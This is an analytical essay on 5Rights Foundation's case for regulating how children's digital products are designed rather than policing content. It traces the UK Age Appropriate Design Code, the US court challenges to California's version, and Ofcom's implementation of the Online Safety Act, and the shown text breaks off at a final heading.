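# 5Rights Foundation's case for regulating product design rather than content

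## Origins of the argument, 2012 to 2018

5Rights Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for laws on how companies build the digital products children use. Its founder, Beeban Kidron, is a former film director who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, meaning she belongs to no party. The charity argues that laws protect children better when they govern a product's features, default settings, data use and recommendation systems than when they mainly tell companies which posts to take down. This approach is called design regulation. Content moderation means finding particular posts, images or messages and removing or hiding them, usually after publication.

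Kidron began the campaign in 2012, and by 2014 it was called iRights. Kidron (2014) asked peers to consider the bearing of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child on children's lives online, in a Lords debate of that title on the treaty's 25th anniversary. In July 2015 she presented the campaign's framework under a new name, 5Rights (UK Safer Internet Centre, *iRights launch*, 2015). The law firm Michelmores listed the original five as the rights to remove, to know, to safety and support, to informed and conscious choices, and to digital literacy. Under the right to remove, as LSE (2015) described it, children should be able to edit or delete their own posts easily.

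Most of those rights equip a child to cope with a product, but the early argument also included a demand that companies change the product. In a speech for the UN's Broadband Commission, Kidron (2015) warned of "a technology designed to be compulsive" and said children's rights "must be hardwired into the structures of the digital world". Over time, changing the product became the main demand. 5Rights Foundation has since dropped digital literacy from its list of five rights, which now consists of privacy, safety, development, agency and participation.

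The campaign became a registered charity in 2018. That June it published *Disrupted Childhood*, a report on "persuasive design", meaning features that keep people using a service. The charity says it has never taken money from technology companies and never will. iRights' early supporters included Microsoft, Sky and children's charities such as the NSPCC, but Michelmores does not describe them as funders. 5Rights Foundation lists the Oak Foundation, Omidyar and the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association, among its backers. It spent £1.69 million in 2025/26. 5Rights Foundation (2025) announced in June 2025 that Peter Wanless, a former head of the NSPCC, would succeed Kidron as chair. She became honorary president.

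### The argument in five steps

5Rights Foundation's *Five Year Strategy* (2024) sets out the charity's theory of change, which explains how its work should improve children's lives. The plan covers 2020 to 2025, and its text dates from about late 2019. It groups obstacles and remedies by audience: developers, policymakers, civil society and children. One obstacle is that people think of regulation as punishing harm afterwards and overlook how design can prevent it. The underlying causal argument has five steps and appears across several of the charity's documents.

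1. Business models reward attention and data. A company that sells advertising gains when users stay longer, bring in other people and interact more. In 5Rights Foundation's *Towards an Internet Safety Strategy* (2019), a paper written to influence forthcoming British legislation, the charity called data the driver of most commercial design decisions.
2. Features serve those aims. Autoplay starts the next video without a click, infinite scroll takes away the bottom of the page, and constant notifications fetch back a user who has left.
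3. These features expose children to risk at scale, because every child on the service meets them. The risks include harmful material, but also contact with dangerous strangers, bullying and commercial pressure.
4. Companies change the features when the law requires it. They raise default privacy settings, redesign recommender systems (the software that chooses what a user sees) and restrict targeted advertising.
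5. A change made for one large market can spread to others. The 2019 paper's example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which it credited with changing service design around the world.

5Rights Foundation's *Building a digital environment designed with children in mind* (March 2026), a blueprint for legislators, gives the fullest account of the first three steps. One chart links each business aim to a design strategy and a result for children. Companies want to maximise time spent, so they remove friction, and children find it hard to stop. They want reach, so they promote ever larger networks, and a child who goes offline feels left out. They want interaction, so they display measures of popularity, and children come under pressure to win approval.

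The evidence for the commercial motive is good, since some of it comes from the companies. 5Rights cites an internal TikTok estimate that users need 35 minutes on the app to form a habit. The evidence on exposure is weaker than it sounds. 5Rights' researchers found that a child could get from trampolining to pro-anorexia material in three clicks, which shows that the route exists, but not how many children take it or what happens to those who do.

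5Rights Foundation's *Strategy 2025-2030* (2026) credits the charity's work with freeing more than 220 million children from endless autoplay on YouTube. The charity estimated such figures from each service's total number of regular users, because companies will not release detailed data on children. The figure therefore estimates how many children the change reached and doesn't show whether it affected their sleep or mood. 5Rights also concedes in the blueprint that breaking the rules is often a rational business decision, because fines amount to a fraction of a day's or a week's revenue. Its fourth step therefore needs enforcement as well as a statute.

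The claim about spread has the weakest support of the five. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Trustees' Report* (2024) for the year to March 2022, executives from Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram promised the US Senate that they would extend British protections to children globally. Four years later, however, the blueprint said that children in different countries get unequal protection on the same products. Protections can evidently spread, but 5Rights does not rely on this and wants binding protections in at least five "pivotal jurisdictions" by 2030.

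### What the other remedies leave out

In the blueprint, 5Rights calls taking down harmful posts "necessary" but objects that it is narrow. The charity's short summary of the same title groups content removal with digital literacy and "user empowerment" as responses to "the most egregious and visible symptoms rather than the root causes".

The complaint about removal is that it comes too late and covers too little. A moderator usually acts only after a post is up. Taking it down doesn't change the system that promoted it or address risks that involve no bad post, such as a stranger's friend request or a game that pushes a child to spend. Generative AI makes moderation harder because it makes harmful material easier to produce.

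The objection to relying on digital literacy is that it puts the burden on children. Noel Armando, a 19-year-old from Panama whom 5Rights quotes, doubts that a seven-year-old can "outwit a system designed by a thousand PhDs to be addictive". The lessons also have gaps. The 2019 paper reports that, of 73 literacy programmes reviewed by BT and 5Rights, 50 taught e-safety and only one dealt with commercial drivers and design. That finding could equally support better lessons, and 5Rights did ask for a fuller school curriculum, but it argued that teaching must not replace enforceable design standards.

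"User empowerment" means tools such as blocking, muting, screen-time prompts and parental controls. These leave the risky feature running and make the child or parent responsible for managing it. 5Rights also says that many of them do not work, citing a 2025 review in which Arturo Béjar and several campaign groups judged two-thirds of Instagram's teen safety features substantially ineffective or nonexistent. Campaigners produced that figure, so it deserves some caution, but research supported by technology companies also shows low take-up of parental controls.

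5Rights instead wants digital products to be regulated like those of other industries. In food, aviation and medicine, according to the summary, products cannot reach the market "without demonstrating safety". In his preface to the 2019 paper, William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust made an economic case for this approach. He argued that a product's maker has little reason to prevent damage when society pays for it, and that regulation shifts the cost back to the maker.

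The comparison is less exact than the summary suggests. A new drug or airliner needs approval before it can be sold, while most food is sold under general safety rules, with inspections and recalls afterwards. Engineers also know fairly well what a failed wing looks like. Harm from a video feed is harder to define because it may depend on what the feed shows and which child is watching. The analogy supports a duty to look for foreseeable risks before launch more than it supports pre-certification, the stricter requirement that an independent body find a service safe before children may use it.

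### One child, two kinds of rule

Suppose a 13-year-old girl watches a workout clip to the end. The recommender system records this as interest and offers her another, then a video of someone's very small meals, then several about fasting. Autoplay starts each video when the previous one ends. She puts the phone down at eleven, but picks it up again when a notification arrives.

Under a removal rule, the company must find each video, decide whether it breaks the rule and take it down. It will probably remove a video that openly urges starvation. Many others will stay up, because a person describing a meagre lunch has broken no rule, and the harm, if there is any, comes from seeing forty such videos in a row. Even when the company removes one, the recommender shows the most similar video in its place. Unlike design rules, however, removal makes the worst videos unavailable to everyone, including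 a child who searches for one or gets the link from a friend.

Design rules act on the sequence of videos. A rule on recommendations would require the company to check whether its system builds such sequences for children and prevent this. A rule on defaults would switch off autoplay on her account, so that she has to choose each further video. 5Rights emphasizes defaults because, it reports, over 95% of users never change them. It also wants any setting a child loosens to return to the most protective level when the session ends. A rule on notifications would keep her phone silent at night. The fasting videos would remain on the service, and a determined 13-year-old could still find them.

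A company can turn off autoplay and night-time notifications without knowing what any video is about, but it has to identify extreme dieting videos to stop recommending runs of them.

### Why the case rests on children's rights

Her age also matters because she has just outgrown COPPA, the main US children's privacy law, which requires parental consent for data collection only below 13. 5Rights regards that threshold as the product of political bargaining, with no basis in psychology. It takes its own from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which defines a child as anyone under 18 unless national law sets majority earlier. The charity also argues for including teenagers on the practical grounds that parents supervise them less and they take more risks. But it does not want a 17-year-old treated like a seven-year-old. It reads the Convention's phrase "evolving capacities" as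 a duty to give children agency as early as possible while protecting them for as long as possible.

The Convention predates children's use of the web, and it binds states, not companies. The Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed both points in general comment No. 25, adopted in March 2021. A general comment is a UN committee's authoritative explanation of how a treaty applies. LSE's *Baroness Beeban Kidron OBE* notes that the 196 states party to the Convention will have to report on the general comment's provisions. In it, the Committee calls on states to require companies to assess their effects on children's rights, and to stop businesses targeting children with techniques "designed to prioritize commercial interests over those of the child". The second of these demands is close to the second step of the 5Rights argument. 5Rights helped the Committee write the document, which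 explains the resemblance. When 5Rights cites the general comment, it is therefore partly citing its own work, though a UN body has since adopted the text. The United States, home to many of the companies concerned, is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention.

Because 5Rights rests its case on rights rather than on safety alone, it must also account for the freedoms the Convention gives children, including rights to expression, information, play and a say in decisions about them. A company that made the 13-year-old perfectly safe by shutting her out would, on this view, have failed her. The Digital Futures Commission's *Child Rights by Design* (2023), guidance for product teams that 5Rights published, lists participation and agency among its 11 principles, along with privacy and safety. Sonia Livingstone and Kruakae Pothong, who wrote the guidance, complain that most work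 in the field stops at the "hygiene" factors of safety and security.

5Rights says in the blueprint that when these rights conflict, the final decision belongs to the state and cannot pass to a technology company. It says children's views deserve due weight but do not settle what is in their best interests.

### Is a rule on recommendations a rule on content?

Critics of design regulation can use dieting videos as an example. If a law forbids a company to recommend them to children, the company must decide which videos count and then treat them worse than cookery videos because of what they show. That looks like regulating content, though the videos become harder to find instead of being deleted. Being hidden may feel much the same as being deleted to someone whose audience comes almost entirely from recommendations.

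These critics can cite the blueprint itself. One of its ten principles lists practices to prohibit, and the list puts "recommending harmful material" beside autoplay and excessive notifications as though they were all the same kind of practice. The blueprint's example laws for that principle include a very broad content rule, a 2023 Chinese regulation that bars anyone from producing or publishing information that may affect minors' physical and mental health.

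Much of 5Rights' programme applies regardless of content, including rules on autoplay, notifications, location tracking, public profiles and default privacy. In 2019 the charity argued that such features get less attention than content but arguably affect children more. It said then that design standards "must not be restricted to content", so it did not rule out regulating content as well.

Another reply is that legislators could regulate what recommenders are designed to achieve and leave the subject matter of videos alone. 5Rights says these systems favour whatever provokes strong emotion because they are designed to increase engagement. A legislator could therefore, for instance, forbid companies to rank videos for children by predicted watch time. This would answer the critics fairly well, but a less precise recommender may also fail to show a child the videos that would help her.

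In its last reply, 5Rights accepts that some of these rules restrict content and defends them. In the 2019 paper it wrote that a child's freedom of expression "does not have automatic priority over other rights", and that the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate limits on it. It added that a hostile environment also silences people, especially teenage girls. Of the three replies, only this one covers a ban on recommending harmful material. The position is respectable in European human rights law, where courts weigh one right against another. It is harder to defend in the United States, where state laws modelled on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code have faced free speech challenges.

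## The Age Appropriate Design Code and its American copies, 2017 to 2026

5Rights won its first binding design rules through a bill on data protection. In December 2017 the House of Lords was debating how to fit the GDPR into British law, including a plan to let children consent to online data collection from the age of 13. Kidron proposed that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, should write a code on how online services treat all children. She had already agreed the terms with the government, and a minister and peers from both main parties had signed her amendments.

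The sponsors wanted more than privacy notices. According to Hansard (2017), the official record of Parliament, Kidron told peers that the regulator would have to consider location tracking, private default settings and features with "the sole purpose of making a user stay online". The minister, Lord Ashton, included strategies for extending engagement in the minimum standards the government would send to the regulator.

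The proposal became section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The section requires the Information Commissioner to set standards of "age-appropriate design", defined as design that suits children and meets their development needs. The Commissioner must have regard to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child when writing the standards. The section covers only services that process personal data and exempts preventive and counselling services.

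Data protection law suited 5Rights because most of the features it objects to run on personal data. A recommender system needs a record of what a child has watched, and a targeted advert needs a profile of her. If a rule stops the 13-year-old's viewing history from shaping her feed by default, nobody has to decide which of the fasting videos are harmful. But data law does little to restrict features that use no personal data, such as a player that automatically starts the next episode of every series. And if a rule forbids uses of data that damage a child's wellbeing, somebody has to decide what counts as damage, which can mean judging content again.

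### What the code requires

The ICO consulted on a draft in April 2019. The final code took effect on 2 September 2020, and companies had 12 months to adapt. Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself. According to Hansard, Lord Ashton explained that a company may comply with data protection law in another way, but must be able to show that it has done so. Courts, and the ICO when it investigates, must take relevant parts of the code into account. Fines under the law behind the code can reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*.

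The code applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", whether or not their makers intended them for children. During the debate Lady Howe asked whether it would cover only Facebook's new chat app for six- to twelve-year-olds or Facebook itself as well. The wording covers both if children are likely to use them. The code also protects 16- and 17-year-olds, who are well past the age of consent for data collection.

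The final code has 15 standards. The first makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design, wording taken from the UN Convention. This is a little weaker than Kidron's statement to the Lords that these interests would come above everything else. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, quotes two others that deal directly with product settings. Standard 7 requires settings to be "high privacy" by default, and standard 12 requires features that rely on profiling to be off by default. A company can depart from either for a compelling reason. The standard on nudge techniques tells companies not to steer children into giving up unnecessary data or turning off privacy protections.

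### The objection about age checks

To treat children differently, a company first has to know which of its users are children. Coadec, which lobbies for British technology start-ups, warned in May 2019 that the draft would mean "age-gating across the internet" and "huge amounts of data collection". Heather Burns, a policy specialist who led work on Coadec's response, argued in a personal post that businesses which had never asked a user's age would have to collect passport or credit card details from everyone, adults included (Burns, 2019). On this argument, a rule meant to minimise data about children would lead companies to collect more of it.

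She also objected to the cost of complying. Nobody had assessed the code's economic impact, and she expected companies to have only three months to comply. She wrote that the American giants whose conduct had inspired the code could easily afford it, while small firms would struggle and some foreign ones would block British users.

The final code addressed part of this criticism. Burns acknowledged in an update that the ICO had retreated from mandatory age verification to "age assurance", which lets companies choose how they estimate or check ages. Companies also got a full year to prepare, and in June 2020 the responsible minister, Oliver Dowden, promised that the ICO would carry out the economic assessment Coadec had requested. Burns still thought the code could become a back door to age checks across the British internet.

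A company can also avoid age checks by applying the code's standards to all its users, Wood explains, because it then has no need to know who is a child. The draft already contained a version of this option. Burns took it as a way of limiting children's access, but it is hard to see why, since a service that gives everybody private settings has no reason to exclude anyone. The difficulty is commercial. A recipe site that collects little data can treat all its visitors as children at almost no cost. The option works least well for the services that children use most, because a social network that depends on targeted advertising would have to stop profiling adults by default, which gives it a strong reason to check ages instead.

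Age checks did spread, though much of the pressure came from a later law, the Online Safety Act. Wood found only four announcements about age assurance from Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and early 2024. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) reports that two years later he found at least one method in use on 46 of 70 platforms, many of which cited the Act. In a 2026 Internet Matters study, which Posos Devrani also cites, almost half of children said the checks were easy to bypass, and around a third said they had done so. Burns was right that British regulation would bring age checks to much of the internet, but this evidence suggests the code was not the main cause.

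### What companies changed

In *UK's Age Appropriate Design Code*, 5Rights Foundation credits the code with making children's accounts private by default, turning off overnight notifications and ending targeted advertising based on profiling. The fullest check on such claims is Wood's 2024 study, which has close ties to both the campaign and the regulator. Its publisher, the Digital Futures for Children centre, is a joint venture of 5Rights and the London School of Economics, and Kidron co-wrote the foreword. LSE's *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* identifies Wood as a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the code.

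Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announced changes to children's privacy and safety, and recorded each one by date and type. He counted 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021, when the code's transition period ended. Of the 128, 63 were changes "by default", and only 12 of those came before 2021. He also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, and eight replied, none of them fully.

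Some of the changes were substantial. In July 2021 Instagram began making accounts private for new users under 16, with a higher age limit in some countries. Google switched off location history for under-18s and did not let them turn it back on. Meta stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests, leaving only age, gender and location.

The timing makes it likely that the code influenced companies, but the evidence is circumstantial. Only five of the announcements cited a specific law, and none cited the code. The companies also chose what to publish, and a count gives a small adjustment the same weight as a redesign. Above all, Wood measured changes to products, not children's wellbeing. He called for further research on the practical benefits, including whether children get round the new defaults by opening adult accounts.

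His data also complicate the claim that design rules can leave content alone. Wood classed 56 of the 128 changes as responses to content risks, more than for any other kind of risk. For example, YouTube decided in November 2023 to limit how often it recommends to teenagers videos that idealise certain body weights. This changed a recommender system, but Google had to identify the videos first. Wood thinks newer British and EU laws, which deal with harmful content explicitly, were probably the main reason for such changes.

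5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), a follow-up covering 2024 to 2026, was less encouraging. It reports 108 changes across 70 platforms, but also a shift by some major companies from default protections to tools that parents or children must switch on themselves, an approach 5Rights has long criticised. Posos Devrani, a communication scholar in Istanbul, suggests that the four biggest companies had already built their main defaults and then turned to parental controls, which are easier to announce and harder to verify. She concludes that regulation can clearly change what platforms do, but that nobody yet knows whether the changes make children safer.

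### The regulator's record

5Rights argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that weak enforcement has encouraged poor practice by the largest companies. The ICO's best-known penalty in this field is the £12.7 million fine it imposed on TikTok in 2023 for its handling of data from children under 13. The regulator estimated that up to 1.4 million British children below that age were using the app in 2020. TikTok appealed the fine. The case is poor evidence of how the ICO enforces the code, because the fine was for breaches of the GDPR and the estimate covers the year before companies had to meet the code.

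In its 2023 evaluation of the code, the ICO stressed that other governments had copied the approach and that some large platforms had introduced protections beyond the UK. In April 2024 the regulator began a programme on recommender systems, default privacy and location settings, targeted advertising and under-13s, and it added mobile games in 2025. By then 5Rights was complaining that the ICO had had enforcement powers for over three years and was still reporting widespread misuse of children's data. In its 2026 summary, the charity is somewhat more positive and finds "stronger indications" that enforcement is emerging.

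### California's law in court

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It borrowed the "likely to be accessed" test, the high-privacy defaults and the limits on profiling. It also banned certain "dark patterns" (interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose) and required companies to assess the risks to children before launching a new service or feature. Penalties ran up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. In 2023 a federal judge blocked the entire Act because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

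The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and got a mixed result. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), three judges agreed that the impact assessment regulated speech. It required companies to give the government their opinions on what might harm children and then to reduce children's exposure to it. In the judges' view, this turned private businesses into censors for the state.

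California replied that a company could assess the risks of its data practices without judging any content. The judges tested this argument on the state's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material on the subject. They reasoned that the company cannot tell whether that is a risk until it decides what sort of eating disorder content is harmful. The judges also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters and teaching families to use them. 5Rights regards those remedies as inadequate.

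The ruling did not reject design rules in general. The Ninth Circuit held that most of the other disputed provisions did not necessarily affect protected speech in most of their uses, and that it was unclear whether a dark pattern was speech at all. The judges left open whether a state could require a narrower assessment limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data. The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the result but wanted the rest of the Act struck down too. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman (2024) argued that the Act harms children and "advances censorship".

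In March 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole Act again, this time reasoning that a company cannot work out whether children are likely to use its service without examining its content. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in March 2026, because a ride-hailing or ticketing company can learn from its user data that children are among its customers, whatever it publishes. NetChoice had challenged the Act as a whole, so it had to show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the legitimate ones, but it had not documented the full range of either.

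The judges lifted the block on the age estimation requirement for similar reasons. They also pointed out that a company could avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. The same option had partly met Burns's objection in Britain, and it helped California in court.

The limits on data use and dark patterns stayed blocked because they were vague, not because they regulated speech. Several of them depended on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. The Ninth Circuit noted that this might mean anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of one. California also could not resolve the vagueness of "best interests of children" by pointing to family law, because a custody judge applies that test to one child after hearing the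 facts, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to all children.

That reasoning is awkward for 5Rights, because the best interests of the child is the first standard of the British code. The ICO can explain a broad standard through guidance and ask whether a company acted reasonably, but American courts want a law that carries penalties to spell out what it forbids. A ban on sending children notifications at night would be far less open to this complaint than a ban on harming their wellbeing, though companies could also design around it more easily.

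Both sides claimed the 2026 decision as a victory. NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked. The privacy group EPIC, in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), presented the ruling as a rebuke to NetChoice's habit of challenging entire laws. The injunction no longer covers the Act as a whole or its rule on high-privacy defaults. Even so, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the Act might remain unenforceable for some time, because California had agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal. None of these rulings is a final judgment on whether the Act is constitutional.

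### Other American laws and lawsuits

A second California law, SB 976, has fared better by targeting one feature, the personalised feed. In August 2026 a judge refused to block it. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he regarded a minor's personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as free speech. His reasoning supports the idea that legislators can regulate how a recommender works without ruling on what it recommends.

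Vermont and Nebraska both passed design codes in 2025, and 5Rights Foundation counts them among the British code's descendants. Nebraska's legislature set its law to start on 1 January 2026. Vermont's legislature chose 1 January 2027, so its law does not yet bind companies. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in either state, though judges there may follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

Product liability law, which lets people claim damages for injuries from defective products, is another test of whether design can be separated from content, and so far the two have been only partly separated. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of lawsuits about social media's effects on young people, considered each alleged defect separately. She let claims proceed over weak parental controls, poor age verification and accounts that were hard to delete.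 She rejected design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use, because she saw these as ways of publishing other people's material, which a federal law called Section 230 protects. The rejected claims included the features that matter most to the 5Rights argument, though she allowed claims that the companies had failed to warn users about such features.

### A duty in the statute itself

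In Britain, the main legal weakness was instead that companies could treat the code as optional guidance. Parliament responded in 2025 by amending Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which deals with data protection by design and by default. Kidron and the government jointly proposed the change as part of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. According to 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*, the amendment requires any service that children are likely to use to take account of how best to protect and support them, their claim to specific protection for their data, and their different needs at different ages.

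The new duty requires companies to take children's needs into account when designing how they use data, and the code remains guidance on how to do that. The charity therefore slightly overstated the change when it told companies that they must now follow the code "by law". Lord Vallance, the minister, distinguished between the two when he said that companies already following the code "should not find it difficult to comply with the new duty". The change should still help the regulator, because the ICO previously had to argue that ignoring the code breached more general principles and can now rely on a duty specifically about children. The duty's terms are about as broad as those that the American judges found too vague, so much depends on how the ICO interprets them. The ICO is due to review the code under the same legislation, and 5Rights Foundation wants it to strengthen the protections,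 particularly in education technology and AI.

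## From a duty of care to bans and certification, 2019 to 2026

The Age Appropriate Design Code regulates companies through their use of children's data. A later British law, the Online Safety Act 2023, covers more of what happens on a service. The idea behind it came from Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, who wrote the preface to 5Rights' 2019 paper. Working with the Carnegie UK Trust, they proposed a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to assess and reduce foreseeable harm to their users. They borrowed from workplace law, which requires employers to look for hazards in their own factories, so Parliament does not have to list every dangerous machine.

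Jeremy Wright was culture secretary when the government adopted the model in its white paper of April 2019. At the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 3 November 2026, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), he recalled choosing between a duty of care and a list of dos and don'ts. Woods and Perrin persuaded him that a list would be out of date almost as soon as he had finished it. Woods told the committee that it is also fair to make a company answer for its service's design, because the company controls that design and the design influences what people see and do there.

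### Design and content in the Act

Kidron sat on the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the UK's draft *Online Safety Bill*, and she pressed for the law to treat design as a source of harm in itself. One of her amendments to the bill would have made companies assess "features, functionalities or behaviours" that harm children, separately from the risk of encountering harmful content.

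The Act covers design. Section 1 says services must be "safe by design" and give children a higher standard of protection than adults. Companies must consider their features and algorithms when they assess risks to children, and their safety duties cover the design of both. But the Act defines the harms to children by type of content. Companies must prevent children from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in at-risk age groups from a second list of content, which includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. A third category covers other harmful material, of which the communications regulator, Ofcom, has so far identified two kinds, "depression content" and "body stigma content".

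Under these duties, a feature matters mainly because of the content it leads children to. The company has a problem under the Act if autoplay takes the 13-year-old from a workout clip to forty videos about fasting, but probably not if it keeps her awake until two in the morning with cookery videos. The law covers more than single posts, since Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* recognises that harm can be cumulative, but the content that accumulates still has to be harmful.

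Kidron thought Parliament had gone further. At the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Online Safety Act* (2025) hearing that September, she complained that her provision on addiction, "in its own pure terms and not around content", had not been adequately reflected. "Safe by design" didn't fill the gap because the Act doesn't clearly define it, as Woods pointed out at the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media age restrictions* (2026) hearing in March. She said other product safety regimes set an order of priority in which the maker first tries to design out the hazard, then manages whatever remains, and turns to remedies last.

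### How Ofcom turned the duties into measures

Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect on 25 July 2025. A company whose service children are likely to use must assess the risks and then act on them. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* lists risk factors, including recommender systems and group messaging, and explains how each could lead children to harmful content. The codes recommend measures such as age checks, faster takedown and keeping harmful material out of children's feeds.

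A company that adopts the measures Ofcom recommends is treated as complying, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. It may use other methods, but it then loses that protection. Kidron told the 2025 hearing that this discourages companies from trying something better and requires Ofcom to be right about every solution. She wanted the regulator to set the required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Viscount Colville, a member of the committee, asked why this was a problem, since a company can do everything on Ofcom's list and then do more. Rani Govender of the NSPCC replied that a company may discover a new danger in its own data, find no measure in the code that covers it, and have no obligation to act.

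Ofcom's risk register identifies livestreaming as a serious danger to children, but Kidron told MPs in March 2026 that the code contained no measure on it, so a company could let children broadcast live and still comply. Woods added that Ofcom had since consulted on controls. These would limit how strangers interact with a child's broadcast, for instance through gifts and comments, but would not restrict the broadcasting itself.

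Other campaigners have made similar complaints. In slides from March 2026, Maeve Walsh of the Online Safety Act Network listed safety by design as "overlooked", criticised Ofcom's narrow reading of risk assessment, and expected the full regime to be in force only in 2028 (Walsh, 2026). In a Lords debate in October 2025, a peer reported that the Molly Rose Foundation had no confidence that the Act would prevent another death like that of Molly Russell, the 14-year-old the foundation is named after (Parallel Parliament, *Motion to Regret*, 2025).

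Ofcom has a reasonable defence. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) hearing that a regulator cannot measure compliance or enforce anything until it has written a code. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, presumed that Ofcom demands strong evidence for each measure to survive legal challenges from industry. The resulting regime also covers some design as well as content, since the measure on feeds changes how recommender systems work.

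Other critics think the codes already restrict too much. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, cite examples that BBC Verify found after the duties took effect. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, though it showed no bodies or graphic injuries. X also restricted a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's own website. Misclassification like this is a problem specific to rules that sort content, and turning off autoplay would have restricted neither the video nor the speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, shares Burns's objection to age checks and stresses the loss of anonymity for adults.

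### The finding of no significant change

The first large test of the duties came in May 2026, when Ofcom published *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), which compared the periods before and after they began. Its tracker survey asked children aged 11 to 17 about harmful content in March and April 2025, and again that November and December. About seven in ten reported encountering some in each period, according to the radio station LBC. Personalised feeds were the most common route, at 37% before the duties and 35% after. *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), an article by the Christian charity CARE, puts the overall figure for the later period at 73% over four weeks.

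The results for individual platforms changed more. The Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content* reproduces Ofcom's figures, in which TikTok's share rose nine percentage points to 53%, while Facebook's fell from 38% to 31%. The share for Roblox, a children's game, was 25%.

Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October. The Act requires such a report at least every three years. This one covered the first nine months of the duties and again found no significant change in the proportion of children encountering harmful content. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) adds that Ofcom found no new evidence of a change in how severely the material affects children. Ofcom also recommended moving body stigma and depression content onto the Act's list of priority content,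 which suggests that Wright's warning about lists applies to lists of content too.

The finding is disappointing, but the survey counts only how many children saw harmful material, not how often. If the 13-year-old saw forty fasting videos a month before the duties took effect and sees two now, she counts once in both periods. The survey also relies on children's memories and has no comparison group of similar British children not covered by the law. Most importantly, the headline figure doesn't measure whether children sleep better or find it easier to put the phone down, which are among the main things 5Rights wants design rules to achieve.

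5Rights cannot dismiss the result, however, because keeping harmful material out of children's feeds was the part of the codes closest to its own programme. Reported exposure through feeds fell by only two points, possibly because companies did little. According to CARE, neither TikTok nor YouTube committed to significant changes when Ofcom challenged the industry over feeds, and both said their feeds were already safe.

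### The Act, the regulator or the approach

The peers who questioned Wright, Woods, Damian Collins and Kidron on 3 November began with this finding and asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform. All four witnesses had helped create the Act, as Wright and Woods acknowledged. The transcript is uncorrected.

Wright defended the Act. He thought the stable figures might mean that harms were multiplying as fast as regulation reduced them, but his main complaint was that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Woods agreed and admitted she had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions. Ofcom had concentrated on effective takedown and age verification, which the Act specifically required. She opposed starting again because enforcement had barely begun and companies would have less reason to comply with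 a law that was about to be replaced.

Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, also blamed Ofcom's interpretation of the Act, but on a different point. He believes the Act obliges companies to look for illegal material before anyone complains, and he said Ofcom denied in its written evidence that such a duty exists. His argument is for better content moderation, and Ofcom could accept it in full without any change to default settings.

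In January, Kidron told the Lords that lobbying had weakened the regime Parliament envisaged and that poor implementation had then undermined it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026). She called this "political will failing in practice" rather than a failure of regulation in principle. In March she asked MPs for an end to the safe harbour, a way for individuals to seek redress, and early use of court orders that disrupt a company's business, since she thinks fines do not work.

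Ofcom's caution explains much of the problem, but the Act is also at fault. Kidron would not have needed her amendment if the bill had already treated addictive design as a separate harm. Woods's account is also evidence against relying on a general duty of care alone, because Ofcom acted on specific requirements but hesitated when Parliament had only stated a principle. A broad duty stays useful longer than a list, as Wright argued, but it depends on a regulator willing to interpret it boldly. The strongest case is therefore for an amendment that names a few features, such as autoplay and night-time notifications, within the general duty.

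### The ban on social media for under-16s

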